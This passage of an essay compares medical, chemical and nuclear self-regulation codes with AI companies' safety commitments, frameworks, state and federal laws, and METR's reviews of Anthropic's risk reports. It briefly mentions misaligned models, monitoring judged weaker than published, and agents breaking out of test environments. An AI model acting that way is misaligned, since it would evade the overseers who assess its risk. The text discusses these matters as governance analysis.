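The last condition is especially useful against a code meant to forestall legislation, because a company that says in advance which law it would accept in place of its code will find it harder to oppose that law later.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

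In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the model weights, and to share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments came close to meeting Wagner's last condition, because the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

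These promises did not stop the government from acting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a commitment that was stronger on paper, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

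A legislator could now ask companies to accept a legal duty to do what they had already promised.

### What companies said about state laws

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious test. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Wiener said the bill mostly required large companies to do the testing they had already committed to.

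OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments that would remove the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred and let courts consider the quality of a company's own safety protocol when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. After the legislature had made many of these changes, Dario Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

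If the companies were already keeping their promises, a law requiring the same things should have cost them little. But the bill also created liability, which would explain their opposition. A careful company can reasonably fear liability, because lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and "reasonable care" had no settled meaning for AI. But the threat of a lawsuit would also have given outsiders grounds to believe the promises.

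Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care, and before the final vote the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that without a legal minimum companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, a year after his veto.

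New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became weaker in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, stricter than California's, and gained a new office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked for a federal law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

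Industry money went to both sides. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. In the pollution model, attacking a law's sponsor makes the next campaign for regulation harder, because other legislators will hesitate to put their names to a bill. Anthropic's donation makes it easier. The model treats companies as if they wanted the same thing, so it fits AI only loosely.

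### Replacing state law with federal law

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state laws for AI companies that entered a voluntary partnership with it. This was an unusually direct offer to trade self-restraint for protection from legislation. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times as far too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

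Companies have a fair argument for one national rule. Fifty different laws could require fifty reports on the same model, which would burden small developers most. But pre-emption also removes the option of campaigning for state laws, which is cheaper. Supporters of regulation won in Sacramento and Albany while Congress did nothing, and if only Congress can act, they have to win there. In the worked example, raising the cost of a campaign from 3 to 6 lets companies offer slightly more than 2 instead of slightly more than 5.

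In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The time limit is a safeguard, because Congress would have to act again to keep the states out after three years.

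Senators were negotiating something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A day later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings meeting political intransigence in Washington. That doesn't fit easily with the theory that companies use codes to prevent laws, since some of them were asking for a law and not getting one.

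The one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks at first like a clear case of forestalling legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the point at which self-regulation became Washington's formal response to a series of AI safety failures. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Trump, asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, replied, "Because they're outstanding people". His reply is a strong example of trust inducement in Berlant's sense.

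On the same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would really put self-regulation ahead of their value. Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to prevent passage by unanimous consent.

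The accord probably did not kill Warner's bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that morning, before the signing, that the wider negotiations were stuck. According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the board and the Commerce Department would have too much power, wanted a role for independent judges, and said a federal law must deal with the patchwork of state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson's response is better evidence that the accord forestalled legislation. After the White House meeting, he declined to commit to legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review.

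Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations "over time". This is vaguer than the 2023 expiry clause because it sets no date or triggering event. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders already preparing for a Democratic Congress, which would probably make it easier to campaign for a federal law.

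### Codes that become law

The European Union wrote a code to help companies obey a law that already existed. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the code of practice explains one way to meet them. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show another way that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

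Independent experts, not the companies, drafted this code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large developers had privileged access to the drafters through their own workshops. Under the safety chapter, a developer of the most capable models must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also write a framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. The developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable, but it must justify its proposal to an official who can ask for more.

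California's law leaves more to the developer. Since January 2026 a large developer has had to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also cover topics such as cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models used only internally. But the law does not say how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to hold it back, so a developer can comply by publishing a loose threshold and following it.

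The guild charge against the California law is largely right about its content. The companies had written frameworks before the law required them, and the legislature mostly told them to continue. American courts have similarly judged doctors by the customary standards of their own field. The law's duty to report serious incidents and its protection for whistleblowers are harder to describe as the industry's own standard, because they give outsiders information that a company might prefer to keep private.

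The legal duty to follow the framework also strengthens the weakest assumption in the pollution model. A company now breaks the law if it ignores a promise it has published or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, so a company might sometimes find it cheaper to pay than to comply. But a public finding that it had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

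Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that helps novices make a biological weapon, and another promises to take such a finding into account. Only the first can clearly break its word, so a lawyer at either company would recommend the second version. California requires companies to address a list of topics, so they cannot leave a subject out, but they can still be vague about it. The European code handles this better because an official reads the framework and can object. California could get some of the same benefit by setting a few minimum thresholds and leaving companies free to promise more.

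## Who enforces and rewrites the code

Until recently, no official could object to a vague promise in an AI safety code. Doctors also went a long time without such an official. Percival named no tribunal to enforce his code, and nobody could strike a British doctor off a national register until Parliament created one in 1858.

### The General Medical Council

Parliament gave the register to a new body, now called the General Medical Council (GMC), so that people seeking medical help could tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Brocklehurst (1961), in *Some Lesser-Known Activities of the General Medical Council*, stressed that the Council's job was to safeguard the public, not to advance the profession's welfare. But its first 24 members were all medically qualified. Medical colleges, apothecaries' societies and universities chose 18 of them, and the Queen nominated the other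 six. The Act gave doctors what *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* calls "self-governing authority". By the early twentieth century the Crown and the universities could appoint laymen, but did not do so until 1926.

The Council could strike off a doctor for a criminal conviction or for "infamous conduct in any professional respect". A doctor who lost his registration could still treat patients, but he could not sign death certificates, hold a public post or sue for his fees. Maehle went through the Council's minutes, which record more than 400 disciplinary cases by 1914.

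In 1881 a surgeon named Richard Prosser swore at an inquest that he had examined a dead woman's kidneys and other organs and found the kidneys healthy. He accused Edward O'Leary, who had treated her, of causing her death by negligence, and O'Leary went to prison on a charge of manslaughter. The charge collapsed after two other doctors examined the body and found the kidneys still in place and the other organs apparently only half examined. O'Leary's college in Dublin asked the GMC to strike Prosser off, but the Council's English branch replied that it could not "usefully take action" and mentioned conflicting evidence. After nearly two years the Council decided, without ever summoning either man, that Prosser had not behaved infamously.

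If the Council would not judge a post-mortem that had helped put a man in prison, it was unlikely to judge an ordinary case of bad treatment. Maehle counts this as a shortcoming. The Council could check a doctor's qualifications and morals but had no direct control over how well he did his work.

The Council was much firmer about unqualified assistants. In 1910 it heard the case of David Jones, a Sheffield surgeon with a large practice. His dispenser, William Perry, had no medical qualification but attended a patient named Alice Nicholson when she went into labour with twins and no doctor was available. Jones was busy and let Perry make the next two visits as well. By the time Jones saw her himself, four days after the birth, she had puerperal fever, and she died within days. The Council struck Jones off. The British Medical Association, the doctors' own society, had brought the complaint.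 The rule protected patients, but the association also had an interest in it because every unqualified assistant took a job that a young doctor could have had. A GMC committee had acknowledged this in 1883, though it objected above all to the "fraud on the public".

It is harder to identify an affected patient in the case of Herbert Tibbits, who treated people with weak electric currents. A company paid him in advance to test some of the electrical appliances it sold, and he wrote it a report. In 1894 the Council struck him off for offences connected with this "laudatory certificate", although he said he had not published it himself. Paid endorsements can mislead the public, but Maehle thinks Tibbits's unorthodox treatment also counted against him.

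Jones returned to the register after 30 months. William Robson, an Irish practitioner whom the Council struck off in 1887 for advertising, waited 33 months. The Council could also be severe on a patient's behalf, and it kept a doctor who had sexual relations with a patient off the register for eleven years. Between 1900 and 1914 it dealt with 206 cases, of which 41 concerned advertising or canvassing for patients and 26 concerned unqualified assistants. The Council called advertising contrary to the public interest, but if the American evidence on spectacles applies here, patients probably paid more because of the ban.

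Some doctors wanted the Council to go much further. In 1900 *The Hospital*, a London weekly, reported that many were accusing it of betraying the profession because it would not punish colleagues who took posts with certain medical aid associations, which offered subscribers cheap treatment. Robert Brudenell Carter, who had sat on the Council for many years, replied that "infamous" had to mean something grave, not merely undesirable or even discreditable. The doctors were asking the Council to enforce something close to Percival's common rule on fees, which a pure guild would gladly have done. The Council's legal powers and the need to defend its decisions in court may partly explain why it acted differently.

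Later scandals showed how much the GMC had missed. In the 1990s these included the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol and the murders committed by Harold Shipman, a general practitioner. The GMC now has as many lay members as medical ones. Since 2012 doctors have also had to show periodically that they are still fit to practise, which Percival had left ageing surgeons to judge for themselves.

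### Reform from outside

The GMC mostly enforced rules respectable doctors already accepted. Baker thinks American doctors largely failed to revise their rules after 1903, when the AMA replaced its code with advisory principles. In Mohr's summary of Baker's argument, the profession could no longer settle questions such as what doctors owe patients in an epidemic or how they may experiment on people. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers, lawyers and theologians, together with some sympathetic doctors and scientists, supplied answers, and the government adopted many of them.

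Baker attributes their success to answers that worked, at least in the short run. Informed consent protected patients, a definition of brain death let hospitals carry on without endless disputes, and guidelines from outside gave doctors some legal cover. Mohr adds that some would call this letting medicine "wriggle off the hook". Reform from outside can evidently benefit a profession as well as the people it serves.

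In *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, Baker (2024) gives more of the credit to dissenters, many of them inside medicine: Black civil rights leaders, feminists, doctors who had served in the world wars, and whistleblowers. Some were punished, including one official who lost her rank for insisting that researchers obtain their subjects' informed consent.

The Tuskegee syphilis study shows why people who objected from inside an institution often had to go outside it. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis and left them without proper treatment, even after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, protested to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968. They convened a panel, mostly doctors, which reviewed the study and let it continue. Buxtun then gave the story to a journalist, and the study ended within months of the story's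 publication in 1972. Two years later Congress passed a law that led to independent review boards for research on people.

Mohr raises a serious objection to histories of this kind, including Baker's. He writes that we learn a great deal from them about what the codes said and almost nothing about whether ordinary doctors behaved differently because of them. Most breaches would never have come to light, and if doctors usually did what they personally thought right, the codes were little more than symbolic. We can't settle this from the GMC's minutes, which record only the doctors somebody complained about. We would need to measure the conduct of both people who signed the code and people who didn't, starting before it began. Nobody has such a measure for nineteenth-century medicine, but researchers have one for the American chemical industry.

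### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful companies suffered when others were careless. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose in industries the public thought unsafe or unable to control themselves. The chemical manufacturers' association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

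Members had to follow more than 100 management practices. The code required them to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code but had never done so, partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another.

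King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) could compare members of the association with non-members because American law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases whether or not they belong. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, in standardised units, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This stopped a company from looking clean just because it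 was small or made industrial gases.

Companies that polluted heavily for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the code had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the fall sped up among companies outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their old rate. Perhaps the code led the public to pay more attention to the companies that had not signed it.

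These results have weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic releases are also only one of the things the code covered, so a company could have improved its emergency planning without changing its score.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question in 2013 using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. Because dirty companies are more likely to join, a simple comparison can make the code appear to cause pollution that was there already. They therefore used the characteristics of an owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would join, and used only the predicted part of the variation in membership. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions from all the plants were falling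 by about 4 per cent a year, so the members were roughly four years behind. The method assumes that a company's other plants affect a plant's pollution only through membership, which nobody can fully test. Still, neither pair of researchers found any sign that the code had reduced emissions.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes how self-regulation schemes fail. A dirty company can join to benefit from the reputation of clean ones, then do less than it promised because nobody checks. Companies that stay out also benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found similar weaknesses in an Australian study, and argued that self-regulation alone was not the most effective way to regulate the industry.

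The association did change the programme. An industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Outside certification of the wider programme followed in 2005. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care.

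### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies with nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO presents the grades to a meeting of the industry's chief executives but does not publish them. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

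The political scientist Joseph Rees judged in 1994 that INPO had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The drop fits his view but does not prove it, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. There was also no group of reactors outside INPO to compare with, as there was in the chemical industry.

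INPO had inspectors, which Responsible Care at first lacked. It also had the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan would not work without changes in management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's warning mattered because the company could not restart the plant without the commission's permission.

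The operators were also unusually willing to police each other. There were only a few dozen, and most sold power in their own territories at prices approved by a state regulator, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. All of them expected to suffer if any reactor melted down. AI has even fewer leading companies, but they compete hard for the same customers and staff, and one may gain from another's accident. An AI version of INPO would therefore need a strong government regulator behind it even more than INPO did.

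### Measuring what AI companies do

The 2023 White House commitments had no inspectors and no penalties. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then, using a detailed rubric for each of the eight promises. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

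Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security that it never described would get zero, while one with mediocre security that it described well might score highly. The scores are a fair measure of whether companies kept a promise to be open, but they don't reliably show whether a thief could steal the model weights. Nobody has data on AI developers comparable to the chemical plants' emissions reports, such as a count of how often each company's agents break out of a test environment.

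The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of independent experts to grade the companies. In the December 2025 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D on its plans for controlling AI much more capable than people. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere also score developers on transparency, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the real decline may be smaller.

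Sometimes outsiders cannot even agree on whether a company has broken a promise. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document about it about three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. Google had called the first version experimental and believed the usual report could therefore wait. The politicians had a good argument, because people were already using the model. But the Seoul commitments did not say who decides what counts as a release, and the dispute ended unresolved.

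### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

An author who can amend a code can change a rule instead of breaking it. AI companies revise their frameworks every year or so, and often need to, because the first versions described tests for models that did not exist yet. The important distinction is between revisions that correct a mistake and those that remove a limit just before it would restrict the company.

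OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version dropped persuasion from the list of abilities that OpenAI tracks as possible causes of severe harm. OpenAI said persuasion needed a different approach and could be handled by its rules for users and for its models' behaviour. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, in an update that it said drew on experience with earlier versions and talks with outside experts. Each company may have had good reasons, but moving persuasion to another document does not make a model less persuasive. Until the European code of practice listed manipulation among its risks, no outsider could require either company to test for it.

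The same version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reason is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

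The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent if every leading model is well protected, 10 per cent if one is not, and 11 per cent if two are not, because most attackers need only one such model. The first company to drop its safeguards adds 9 percentage points of risk. The second adds 1, so it can truthfully say that its decision made little difference. But then neither company has much reason to restore its safeguards, because doing so alone would lower the risk by only 1 point, even though it would fall by 10 if both did. A clause of this kind would be safer if it also committed the company to restore its safeguards as soon as the rival did.

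OpenAI's conditions, especially its promise to announce any change, make the clause harder to abuse. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's system is dangerous enough to trigger the clause, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Anthropic's 2024 framework had a similar exception in a footnote, and Google DeepMind has said that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

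In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In October 2024 it extended the normal interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and admitted some minor failures to follow the first version, including finishing a set of tests three days late. In the third version, in February 2026, it went further than adding an exception and dropped its promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It moved many of its strictest measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

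Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had rivals that might not stop. By the time it did, the limit was closer, and the laws and agreements it had hoped would bind its rivals had mostly not arrived. A promise to stop even if rivals don't is worth most in that situation, which is when the company withdrew it. Still, if Anthropic was sure it would not keep the promise, withdrawing it was more honest than leaving it in print.

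Nathan Calvin, who works on AI regulation, included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October 2026. He also objected to a second, weaker document, the company's compliance framework, which by his account has no binding rules about models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei replied by defending both changes as necessary for flexibility and listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, such as supporting California's law and aggressively filtering out dangerous biology. Mowshowitz accepts that these were real sacrifices. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run a month later belongs on the same list, but the company chose the delay itself and was free to end it.

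### METR's reviews of Anthropic

When Anthropic gave up its promise, it offered in return risk reports that outsiders can examine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report published on 14 August 2026 raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations. A company that wrote such reports only for its reputation would probably have left that out, although Anthropic did take almost a year to fix the gap.

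Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the first of these claims for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

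The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, a more capable next model can raise it without anyone breaking a rule. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight, so they may have missed reasons for both confidence and concern.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after the company's comments but none of their conclusions. By then the terms were already improving. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. It also said it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限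 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR had already shown that a review can affect the text. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on AI that automates AI research in an earlier report. In the original, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The second version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR published an appendix explaining the differences.

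The August report covered the same subject, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report, so Anthropic had recently changed the threshold and had also judged whether its models crossed it. It may well have had good technical reasons for the change, but outside review is more valuable when a company sets the threshold for its own models.

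Evaluators with wider access still could not publish everything they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, since helping rivals move faster could itself be dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial lead would give the same one. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. In the earlier pilot covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had withheld little that mattered to the conclusions beyond what the report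 noted.

METR now has roughly the same access at one company as INPO's inspectors have. But it does not set insurance premiums, and it has no equivalent of the nuclear commission to call. If its staff had concluded in November that the risk was high, they could have published that conclusion, but under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic would still have decided whether to stop using the models.

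## Sorting a code's clauses by whom they protect

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. A few pages earlier, it leaves the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to its own chief executive and another company officer. Percival's book was just as mixed, so asking whether a whole code protects the public or its author rarely gets far. The guild charge is more useful if we put five questions to one clause at a time:

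1. Who gains if the author obeys the clause?
2. What does obeying it cost the author?
3. Can an outsider see a breach?
4. Who judges whether the author has broken it?
5. Who can change it?

### Who gains

Berlant and Waddington mostly asked who gains. If only doctors benefit from a rule, the guild charge against it is strong. But many rules benefit several groups. In a 1989 article, Mark Frankel listed eight functions of professional codes, including deterring misconduct and supporting members under pressure, as well as raising the profession's reputation and preserving its entrenched biases. So it helps to ask who has to give way when the interests of a code's author conflict with the public's.

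American engineering codes have differed on whose interests come first. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members that their first professional obligation was to protect a client's or employer's interests. In 1974 a joint council of engineering societies told engineers to hold the public's safety, health and welfare "paramount". The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ban on competitive bidding the Supreme Court struck down, has the same rule. Its code also requires engineers to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if a superior overrules them and this endangers life or property.

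The rule does not specify how safe a bridge has to be, and engineers can lose their jobs for obeying it. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California fired three engineers who had taken their worries about its automatic train controls to a member of its board. Seven months later a fault in the controls sent a train off the end of the line. The engineers sued, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers argued in a brief that an engineer's contract contains an unwritten term protecting anyone who acts to keep the public safe. The parties settled, so the court never ruled on that argument.

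Michael Davis explained in 1991 why such a rule is more than advice to be brave. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Davis argued that a code is an agreement among engineers. If Lund refuses as an engineer, and every other engineer would refuse too, his employer cannot simply find another who will approve the launch. Such a code protects engineers from their managers and astronauts from an unsafe launch, so the benefit to the engineers who wrote it does not count against it.

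Anthropic's policy has no paramountcy rule. The company aims for its models to do the world more good than harm, and each risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since a capable model might help to cure diseases. But Anthropic makes this judgment itself, and it earns money when it decides that the benefits justify the risks.

### What obedience costs

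We learn little from a promise that requires no sacrifice, because a company that did not care about safety could make it too. The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree if less able people find it harder to get one. If everyone found it equally hard, employers would learn nothing about ability from a degree, however expensive it was.

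We should therefore ask what a clause in a safety code would cost a company that was cutting corners. Suppose an annual safety report costs any company $2 million to write. Careful and careless companies can both afford one. Now suppose a company promises to let inspectors read its internal records and publish what they find. A careful company spends $2 million on staff time. A careless one spends the same and also loses customers when the inspectors publish, so only this promise helps outsiders tell the two companies apart.

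We also need a baseline for measuring the burden a clause adds. Davis defines a profession as people in one occupation who organise to earn a living by serving a moral ideal beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality already require. By that standard, a promise to obey the law adds nothing. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2023, but California now requires large developers to do it.

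The burden a clause places on a company can be a misleading guide to whom the clause protects. A company could spend heavily on testing for a danger that its models do not pose. Anthropic's promise not to silence its critics burdens it little as long as former employees have nothing bad to report, but the public would badly need that promise if they did.

### Who can see a breach, and who judges it

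Outsiders cannot object to a breach they cannot see, and sometimes the company that wrote the code cannot see it either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters earlier. Promises about security are especially hard to check. In April 2026 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the company's security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Readers outside the company have no lawful way to test this. But if we reward only what we can see, companies will put their effort into publishing reports on time and neglect security.

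The rule that nobody should judge their own case is much older than Percival, and a famous English statement of it comes from a case about doctors. The College of Physicians in London fined and then jailed Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge medical graduate, for practising without its licence. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke ruled for Bonham, partly on the ground that the College's officers could not act as judges in a case where the College kept half of the fine.

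An AI company that decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell has a similar stake in the answer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

Robert Veatch argued in *A Theory of Medical Ethics* (1981) that doctors lack the authority to write their code alone, because it governs a relationship with two sides. This is a stronger argument for lay members than the hope that they will be wiser, because it applies even if the doctors are honest and know far more than anyone else. For AI, though, it is unclear who the lay members should be, since a model's possible victims are much harder to find than its customers.

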